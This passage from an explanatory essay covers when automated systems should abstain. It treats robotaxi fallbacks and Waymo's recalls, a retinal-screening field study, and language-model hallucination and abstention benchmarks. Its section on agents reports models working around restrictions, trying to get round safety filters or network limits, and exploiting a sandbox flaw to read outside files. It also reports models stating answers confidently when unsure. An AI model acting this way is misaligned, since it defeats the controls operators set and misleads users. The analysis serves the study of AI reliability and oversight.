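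The third option is to refer the case to a person, which takes time. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an automated lane-keeping system normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before it begins to stop the car. At 60 km/h the car travels 167 metres in that time, with the system still driving. The system must therefore request the handover early enough for it to be completed inside the operational envelope.

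### Many abstentions at once

A driverless car can't ask a driver for help, so it may ask remote staff. Suppose each car in a fleet of 600 asks for help once every two hours, which makes five requests a minute, and each request takes a staff member one minute on average. With eight staff and requests arriving at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 3 seconds. If the cars need help independently of one another, the chance that more than 20 need it at the same moment is less than one in ten million.

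Then a power cut puts out the traffic signals in a district where 200 of the cars are driving. Each car reaches a dark signal every four minutes of driving, where it stops and sends staff a request to cross. The eight staff can answer eight requests a minute, even if they ignore the other 400 cars. Each answer lets a car drive for another four minutes, so only 8 × 4 = 32 of the 200 cars are moving at any moment. Of the 168 stopped cars, eight are getting an answer and 160 are waiting, for an average of 160/8 = 20 minutes.

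The company would need more than 40 staff to keep up, five times its usual number. It could also reduce the number of requests by having the cars send them at only one dark signal in 20. The fleet would then send about 5.8 requests a minute, and the average wait would be about 9 seconds. Staff could also confirm once that the signals in the district are out and send that answer to every car there.

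A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Many Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic signals and blocked streets, and the company suspended service that evening. In a statement a few days later, Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed and some answers came late. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

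The cars' caution did harm because they all needed help at once, for the same reason. The average abstention rate is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity a fallback needs. A better guide is the largest number of abstentions that could result from one plausible event, such as a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Abstaining can also cause problems when cases arrive slowly. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google, 2020) is a field study of a model that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. In earlier tests, the model had been about as accurate as specialists. Nurses at clinics in Thailand took and uploaded the photographs, and the system rejected any it classified as too poor to grade.

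In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Most of the clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils were often too small for a clear picture. Nurses could read some of the rejected photographs themselves and found the rejections frustrating. The study's rules required patients with ungradable photographs to see an eye specialist, which for many meant a journey and a day off work, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

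Rejecting a blurred photograph may have prevented a wrong diagnosis, but the fallback was referral to a specialist, and the model was being used because specialists were scarce. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and it aimed to screen 60% of those people. If a fifth of those 2.7 million patients needed a referral because of a poor photograph, each specialist would get 2,700 extra patients.

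The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist first reviewed the rejected photographs with the patient's records, and only patients who needed an examination had to travel. This made the fallback less burdensome without changing the model or its threshold. Better lighting in the clinics could also have reduced rejections by bringing more photographs inside the envelope.

### How people judge the cases they receive

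Estimates of the effect of referral often assume that people judge referred cases as accurately as they would without a model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) made this assumption when they tested CoDoC, a program that learns when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to a clinician. On British breast screening data, CoDoC would have cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. But the clinicians' opinions came from old records, so no clinician was judging a case knowing that a model had referred it.

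People who do know may behave differently. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and choose treatments for hospital patients described in test cases. They compared three conditions on cases the model got wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 56–75% |
| The model's wrong prediction | 56% | 46–66% |
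| A message that the model had abstained | 64% | 54–73% |

Abstaining avoided most of the harm of a wrong prediction. But clinicians who knew that the model had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who worked without AI. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, so they must have made fewer false positive errors. Perhaps they took the abstention as a sign that nothing was clearly wrong. This change matters if a missed illness does more harm than an unnecessary treatment.

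The wording of the message can also help. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked people to judge wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. People were most accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. The two studies are hard to compare because one involved recognising animals and the other deciding on treatments. Developers therefore need to test their own message on their own reviewers.

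Tests of the human reviewer also need to use the cases that the model refers, because these tend to be harder. The first section's total of 60 errors is based on the reviewer getting 10% of the 200 referred cases wrong. A developer who had tested the reviewer only on ordinary cases and found a 5% error rate would have expected 50 in total.

### The robotaxi recalls of 2026

In 2026 Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its robotaxis could operate several times, and sometimes widened them again after making changes. Much of this is public because US companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Such a report starts a recall, though the remedy may be a software update that the cars receive while they stay in service.

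In the first case, on April 20, a Waymo car without passengers came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions were an interim remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report with a permanent remedy. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

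The June recall concerned freeway construction. Waymo listed 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving again on May 19.

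Waymo only promised software improvements in the first version of the report, which NHTSA dates June 17, but described them in the amended version of July 2. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on June 16, began to resume freeway service on June 25 and had updated all 3,871 vehicles by June 29.

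More entries followed in the autumn. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, for example while a crew removes debris (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

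California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. By November 17, when the order became public, Waymo had also paused freeway service elsewhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the service had operated in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

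Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. According to the filings, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6. They did so three more times on November 9, after a November 6 software update meant to reduce such entries. Cones marked the lanes as closed in those three cases, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

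The other recall concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

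| Recall | Vehicles | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | The car detected the water and slowed but did not stop | Interim: no driving where and when floods are likely on faster roads |
| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | Cars passed closure signs and drove between cones | Software to recognise the zones, give them priority and slow down |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Cars entered lanes closed by cones | Interim: no freeway driving |
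| Manual traffic control, November | apparently also 4,488 | A car did not stay stopped as an officer had directed | Software update |

Press figures for the number of cars recalled differ partly because of rounding. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) gives "nearly 3,900" for June, and Wilkins gives over 4,400 for November. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 for the November recalls, which is the June figure. The recalls largely cover the same cars, so adding the figures would count many cars several times.

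### Stating a limit and recognising that a car has crossed it

Excluding closed lanes from the envelope would not have prevented these entries on its own. In Phoenix, the cars passed the signs because they did not recognise them, so they could not have applied a written rule against entering closed ramps. A limit works only if someone states it, the car recognises when it is about to cross it, and the fallback works. Recognition was not enough on the flooded road, where the car detected the water and drove on.

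The interim remedies used limits that are easier to recognise. A car may fail to recognise cones, but it can use a map to identify freeways. A weather forecast can show that floods are likely before any car reaches the water. These limits are more reliable but exclude far more driving. Most freeway trips never meet a closure, but Waymo had to give up all freeway trips to avoid the few that do. Maps can also show closures that road agencies announce in advance, but not a traffic break that police have just started.

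A car must also recognise when a limit stops applying. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The collision involving manual traffic control may be a similar failure, since the officer's instruction still applied after the view of the officer was blocked. A monitor that judges each moment separately can accept a case because the evidence for rejecting it has disappeared. One remedy is to require positive evidence that it is safe to resume, such as the bus retracting its stop arm.

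Hogan argues that driving depends on social behaviour as much as on rules, and that companies will have to solve unexpected situations one at a time. This is a reason to have a fallback for situations the software cannot interpret. For example, the software doesn't have to identify a traffic break if it keeps the car behind any patrol car that has its lights on. But no single fallback suits every situation, since stopping dead in a fast lane could cause a crash.

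### Waymo's account and the regulators'

Waymo attributes the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries from the events in the November recall. It told Gizmodo, the news site Wilkins cites, that the recalls are a standard part of refining its technology. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo paused service in other states to "evaluate our performance", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

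A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment in them, and that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of May 18. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Eleven entries without a collision do not establish that collisions are rare, since they are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision in up to 24% of entries (1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24). Waymo's low rate of serious crashes over its total mileage also does not show whether its cars can handle closed freeway lanes, because those lanes make up a tiny part of that mileage.

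The June filing supports the DMV on whether the incidents were isolated. Twelve of the 13 listed events happened on two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. All the cars run similar software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. A fleet can therefore have many failures at once, just as it can have many abstentions at once. But the record does not include the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate for closures.

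### Revising an envelope under rules set in advance

In June, Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to return to freeways. Its filing lists the software changes and the date service resumed, but gives no error rate before or after the changes and no standard the new software had to meet. Medical device makers in the United States can agree such standards with the regulator beforehand, in a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024.

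The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. The plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
2. The modification protocol states how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and which results count as a pass.
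3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose the FDA has authorised an eye-screening model for one camera. The plan might allow a second camera if the model's sensitivity with it is above 85%, at 95% confidence, on patients whose data were not used in retraining. If the model detects the disease in 23 of 25 patients who have it, its measured sensitivity is 92%, but the lower bound is only about 77%, so the second camera stays outside the envelope. If it detects the disease in 184 of 200, the measured sensitivity is the same, but the lower bound is about 88%, so the maker can add the camera. The Thai trial suggests also limiting how many photographs the system may reject, since it could otherwise pass by rejecting every difficult one.

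Setting the standard first prevents the maker from choosing it after seeing the results. But a plan can cover only foreseen changes, which must generally keep the device within its intended use. A maker who wanted to use the same model to detect a different disease would normally need to submit a new application.

Rules for narrowing an envelope should differ from rules for widening it. Waymo excluded flood-prone conditions after a single incident, on the day it happened, and waiting for a statistically significant result would have been wrong. A plan could list triggers for narrowing in advance, such as one entry into a zone with workers present or an alarm from the sequential drift tests described earlier. Narrowing also carries risks if the fallback is poor, so the plan should state where the excluded cases go.

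### Evidence for reopening a restricted condition

California's restriction stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action works. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways, and has given no timeline.

A fix may not work even after it is installed. Three cars entered closed lanes three days after the update of November 6. In the school bus case, Waymo said it had finished installing its fix by November 17, 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency began to examine that fix on November 6, 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was installed. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it, since more cars were on the road in the months after the fix. Only a rate of incidents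 per school bus encountered would show whether it did.

Replaying the old incidents in simulation is a useful first check, but engineers designed the fix around those incidents, so passing is like doing well on training data. New closures provide stronger evidence. Suppose the standard is at most one wrong entry per 1,000 closures. By the rule of three, showing that the fix meets it takes about 3,000 closures with no wrong entries. If there is one wrong entry, it takes about 4,700. Each closure should count only once, because ten cars that pass the same cones provide little more evidence than one. The closures should also include the kinds that caused trouble, such as those at night or with ramp signs or gaps between cones.

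Driverless cars collect no data in a restricted condition, so the company has to gather this evidence with a different fallback. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter. If test cars met 25 new closures a night, they would need 120 nights to reach 3,000. Whenever a specialist takes over before a closure, the company should count a failure unless it can show that the car would have stayed out of the closure on its own. Otherwise, the specialists' caution would make the software look better than it is.

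The company could then reopen freeways in stages, starting with roads where it knows about every planned closure in advance. At each stage, it would need enough remote staff to handle the most cars that one closure could stop, and a rule for which events would close the road to its cars again.

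## Language models and agents

A robotaxi company can exclude freeways from its operational envelope because a map shows where they are. The developer of a general-purpose language model has no comparable list of conditions. A language model learns to predict what comes next from a large collection of text, and developers then train it further to carry out requests. People can type anything into it, and each user decides the task. Developers usually don't disclose the training text.

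Whether a language model's output is correct depends on the user's task. An invented quotation from a judge may be fine in a novel but disastrous in a court filing, whereas every runway image has one true answer. The model scope, the set of inputs on which the model is correct, is therefore undefined until someone sets the task.

Chemists can compare a new compound with the training data, but outsiders can rarely do this for a language model. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) used the RedPajama models because their training text is public. It counted how often short sequences from each question and answer appeared in that text, then tested whether the counts predicted wrong answers. For general knowledge questions, counts based on the question had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The probability the model assigned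 to its own answer was a better predictor. Adding the counts to this probability raised the accuracy of detecting wrong answers from 64% to 73% on one set of questions, with large differences between runs, but left it at 78% on another. An applicability domain based on such counts would be weak even if every developer published its training data.

### Four reasons to abstain

A language model may need to abstain even when it has plenty of relevant training data. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight.

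| Reason to abstain | Example | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the answer | The birthday of a little-known person | Search, a stronger model or a human expert |
| Nobody has the answer | Next year's winning lottery numbers | A reply that the answer is unknown |
| The question is flawed | The dose for a dog of unstated weight | A question to the user |
| The action is not authorised | Deleting another team's files | A request for permission |

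A confidence threshold helps mainly when the model doesn't know the answer. A model may be certain that a 10-kilogram dog needs 50 milligrams of a drug but not know the weight of the owner's dog, which might be 30 kilograms. It may also be certain that a command will delete the files but not have permission to delete them. More training data would supply some missing facts, but not the dog's weight or the permission.

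### Why scoring rewards guessing

Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, when they lack an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate text. They show that the model will make errors even if that text contains none.

Their proof uses the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. It counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Let m be its error rate on a test where half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Then

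share of wrong statements produced ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where V is the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and δ a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. Pretraining also tends to make δ small, since it favours calibrated probabilities. A model that misjudges 10% of statements will therefore produce at least about 20% wrong ones.

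Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that is missing from its training data. For such facts, the lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of training examples that contain the only mention of a fact, which is also the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Text about obscure people states their birthdays, so a model that imitates it will also state birthdays for people it has no data on.

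The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from about 20% to 8% with a million examples, or to 18% with 100 million, before subtracting δ. The result applies only to pretrained models. For example, a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

Later training could teach a model to reply this way, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is p, answering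 has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models with the same knowledge take a test of 100 questions. Each model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on each of 60 questions and a 25% chance on each of the other 40. One model abstains on those 40 and the other guesses.

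| | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 67 |
| Wrong | 3 | 33 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 57 | 67 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 34 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 48 | −32 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 30 | −230 |

A leaderboard that doesn't penalize wrong answers would rank the guessing model first. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every other test rewarded guessing.

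*Innovation* (2026) objects to the definition of truth in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is whatever the source documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that is absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, so the objection applies less to it, but the paper still assumes error-free training text.

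The argument about scoring is also about incentives and does not measure how much hallucination the scoring causes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers as correct, wrong or "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and leaves out other useful responses, such as a clarifying question. The right penalty depends on the harm an error would do, which the designers of a general benchmark cannot know. Their proposal still improves on scoring that penalises a wrong dose and "I don't know" equally.

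### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench tests a wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. These include questions that have no known answer, a false premise, missing context or unclear intent, and questions about matters of opinion or events after the model's training. The benchmark does not cover unauthorised actions.

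Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often each of 20 models abstained when it should. This ranged from nearly always on one set of questions with no known answer to almost never on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the models they were trained from. The extra training improved accuracy but reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where such models do best. In one test, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in a maths problem, leaving, for example, only "How many apples are left?" The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers.

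Longer reasoning generally raised these two models' accuracy, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain.

Rewarding correct answers may be the cause, because a model trained on solvable problems gains nothing by abstaining. Some evidence comes from a model whose developers published a copy after each training stage. Its abstention improved in most scenarios during the earlier stages, then declined after one that rewarded verifiably correct answers. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

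The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and the program that graded the responses agreed with human graders only 88% of the time. The figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of how current models behave, though it is still a good reason to test abstention after reasoning training.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in late 2026

The best independent figures for current models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

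In Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a higher net score, 33 against 20. In its September results, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an update that drops the questions that had become too easy, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both measures. The next table shows the most accurate model each time, with the last two columns calculated from the first two.

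| Model | Correct | Net score | Wrong | Unanswered or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

Wrong answers fell by two thirds in under a year, although the questions got no easier and may have got harder. Most of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly. When Claude Fable 5.2 did not give a correct answer, it still gave a wrong one about 57% of the time (12/21).

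Gemini 4 Argon did so only 4% of the time, but its net score was at most 64, which implies that it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and Gemini 4 Argon would beat it with as few as 6% of its answers correct. This assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if the instructions stated the heavier penalty.

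A model with little knowledge can also have a low rate of wrong answers among its failures. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

The Claude scores may also include answers from more than one model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Artificial Analysis's broader index, the earlier Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of tasks to an older model, whose answers counted towards the score. The tested version of Fable 5.2 also has a fallback.

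Developers' reports on their own models, known as system cards, show that newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. In July 2026, Anthropic also reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

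### Training a model to abstain or filtering its answers

Developers can train a model to reply "I don't know", or they can leave it unchanged and withhold answers whose confidence is below a threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two approaches at the same acceptance rate. The rates need to match because a model that answers only 5% of questions may have a low error rate merely from answering the easiest ones.

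At an acceptance rate c, they divide the risk on accepted inputs into parts:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. G_ans is the net number of its wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered.

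Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 300 answers, of which 252 are wrong. Then G_dis is 84%, and 148 errors remain among the 700 answers given, a risk of 21%. If a model trained to abstain withholds answers equally well but also gets a net 35 more of the remaining answers right, the risk falls to 113/700 = 16%. The trained model looks better at abstaining, but the whole difference comes from better answers.

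Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They trained the models to abstain using TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and -1 for an error. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained models declined to answer were ones the original models would have got wrong. That share was only 59.5% with a simple threshold on the answer's probability, but 84.6% with a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. TruthRL's remaining advantage was its better answers, which lowered the risk by 5.07 percentage points on average.

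They then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a threshold afterwards, using a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal values. The table gives the average risk at each trained method's acceptance rate.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Original model with semantic entropy | Model trained for accuracy, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
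| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The advantage over TruthRL is small and comes from one of the three models. On the other two, TruthRL's average risk was slightly lower. All the questions had known answers, so the experiment does not show that a threshold can detect a flawed question.

The stronger argument for a threshold is that an operator can adjust it whenever the consequences of an error change, whereas a trained model's acceptance rate is built in. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards for abstaining of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. In eight of nine settings, the acceptance rate varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, the model answered 38% of questions with a reward of −0.5 and 46% with a reward of +0.5, although a higher reward for abstaining should make it answer fewer questions.

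This is a practical problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because better scoring may not produce the intended amount of abstention. TruthRL does not test the proposal directly, since it does not state a confidence target with each question. But Zhang and colleagues add that asking a trained model to answer more or less often also works poorly.

### Predicting success before answering

A threshold on an answer can be applied only after the model has produced the answer, which can take a lot of computation for a long task. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models to decide beforehand whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. They had each model try every problem five times. They counted a maths problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if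 at least three were.

They compared supervised training, in which the model imitates the right decisions, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its decision is right. Training can change the ability that the model is supposed to predict, so they measured that ability again afterwards. Models that learned only to output the decision kept on average 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. With reinforcement learning, performance was unchanged or slightly better.

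Yang and colleagues scored the decisions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to "solve" and "delegate" and is 1 when every decision is right. For a 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the score in maths from 0.51 to 0.80. Checking whether five complete answers agreed scored 0.78 but required far more text. Scores after reinforcement learning were lower in science than in maths, ranging from 0.57 to 0.69 across the six models.

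A model that delegates the right number of problems can still delegate the wrong ones. One supervised version of that model chose to solve 82.4% of maths problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of decisions were right. The standard for maths is also lenient, since "solve" counts as right even for a problem that the model gets wrong four times out of five. A developer who needs a reliable first answer would have to train on stricter labels.

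A model's stated confidence can also stay high when evidence is missing. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, with up to 18 frames from each. Accepting only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71, which were 63.7% of the total, lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%. When Ortiz supplied only six frames, the median confidence stayed at 0.9.

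The six-frame results only weakly support this. Confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames, and accuracy fell by only 3.8 points while average confidence fell by 2.8. The same threshold still worked, accepting 53.7% of the questions with an error rate of 9.3%. A test that showed only the first half of each video and used the model's internal probabilities as confidence is a better example. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points, but average confidence fell by only 1.0.

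### When abstaining means stopping

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending emails. It may have to abstain partway through a task if nobody has authorised the next step. It can't use confidence to decide when to do this, because it can be almost certain that an unauthorised step would work.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that in most of the unintended actions the company found, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. By contrast, Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it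 is a statement of intent and not evidence of how any model behaves.

The argument about scoring also applies to agents. If a coding test checks only whether the finished program works, an agent that stops at a restriction scores 0, while one that bypasses it can score 1. A penalty helps only if the grader detects the violation. If a detected violation scores −9, breaking the rule to finish the task still scores higher on average than stopping when the grader catches fewer than one violation in ten.

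Anthropic's July system card reports that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions during internal use. These attempts, together with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses and were aimed at completing the user's task. But a long task can involve hundreds of responses. If attempts were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.01%, a task with 300 responses would have about a 3% chance of including at least one. Most responses probably never meet a restriction, so the share of restrictions the agent met and tried to bypass would be a more useful figure.

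Operators can also limit an agent from outside, by withholding passwords or running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. These limits also need testing. In an external test that Anthropic reported, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

Stopping partway through a task can itself cause harm. If an agent is moving 1,000 customer records between databases and stops after moving 600, neither database is complete. The operator could require the agent to copy and check all the records before deleting any, so that it can stop at any point without losing data.

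### Envelopes for particular tasks

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything people might ask, but a business can choose one task, such as handling refunds for an online shop, and test an agent on that.

| Part of the envelope | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Refunds for orders from the past 30 days | Real requests with known right decisions, including flawed and unauthorised ones |
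| Actions | Refunds of up to $50 through one payment tool | Attempts to exceed the limit, all of which the tool must refuse |
| Model | One version, with fixed instructions and any fallback model | The same tests again after every change |
| Abstention | Staff take over | Their error rate on referred cases, and how many they can handle at once |

By the rule of three, 3,000 requests without a wrong refund would show that the error rate is below 0.1%, if future requests come from the same source. Requests in another language would need their own tests, and so would a new version of the model, as the M3-Test results showed.

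A large company can test models on records of its own work. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor raised roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour by GPT-6 Astra as by an earlier model, Sol. This suggests Astra is safer on such tasks. Setting an operational envelope would also require the rate of such behaviour per task and an estimate of how much the monitor misses. The result would not carry over to tasks such as handling refunds.

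Even when an agent's task is narrow, a customer can describe a problem in a way that no test included, or write a message designed to mislead the agent. A limit on the agent's actions is easier to support with evidence, because the payment tool is ordinary software and can refuse any refund above $50 whatever the customer writes. If the tool also allows only one refund per order, the agent can wrongly pay out at most $50,000 on 1,000 orders, and the business can decide whether it could bear that loss.
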